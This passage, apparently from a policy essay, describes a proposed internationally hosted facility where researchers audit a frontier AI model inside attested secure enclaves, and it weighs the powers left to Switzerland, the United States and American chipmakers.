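The machines would encrypt the logs of the researchers' work, and opening them would also require two of the three parties. Code approval is harder to arrange, because the developer could see every experiment. The two sides could agree in advance on a set of basic operations, such as reading or changing activations, and let researchers combine them freely. Reviewers employed by the organisation could check anything outside the set.

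To show that the model was the real one, the approved software could compute a hash of the weights as it loaded them and include it in the attestation report. If the developer also ran its public service on protected machines, researchers could compare the two reports without visiting its data centres. The developer would have to agree to this. The comparison would not reveal undeclared models. Baker and colleagues treat searching for undeclared computing as a separate task.

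Findings would leave the facility through a single exit with a strict size limit. The weights of a frontier model are far too large to take out quickly, although someone might steal them in pieces over time. A size limit also doesn't screen what findings contain, so the organisation's council would still have to decide what to publish, after giving the developer a few days to point out secrets.

### Powers that remain with the host and home states

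Switzerland could still refuse visas, cut off the electricity or end the treaty. Its police could also break their promise and enter the facility. If they reached a machine before it erased its working keys, they might be able to extract the keys with an attack like TEE.fail.

The United States could still withhold the next model, restrict use of the existing one by export order, and punish American researchers who ignored the order. The split key would let the organisation keep working, but doing so could break American law. The Norwegian trustee might face sanctions for helping, and a trustee that depended on American banks or customers would probably give in.

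The design also leaves chipmakers with considerable power. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and attestation depends on their certificates. The US government could press them to stop vouching for the enclave's machines, or to vouch for one that secretly copied the researchers' work. Nothing suggests that it has done either, but a Chinese ministry would have to consider the possibility, and Americans would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly checked designs that chipmakers could build into leading AI chips. They list developing these designs and getting them adopted among the problems still to solve.
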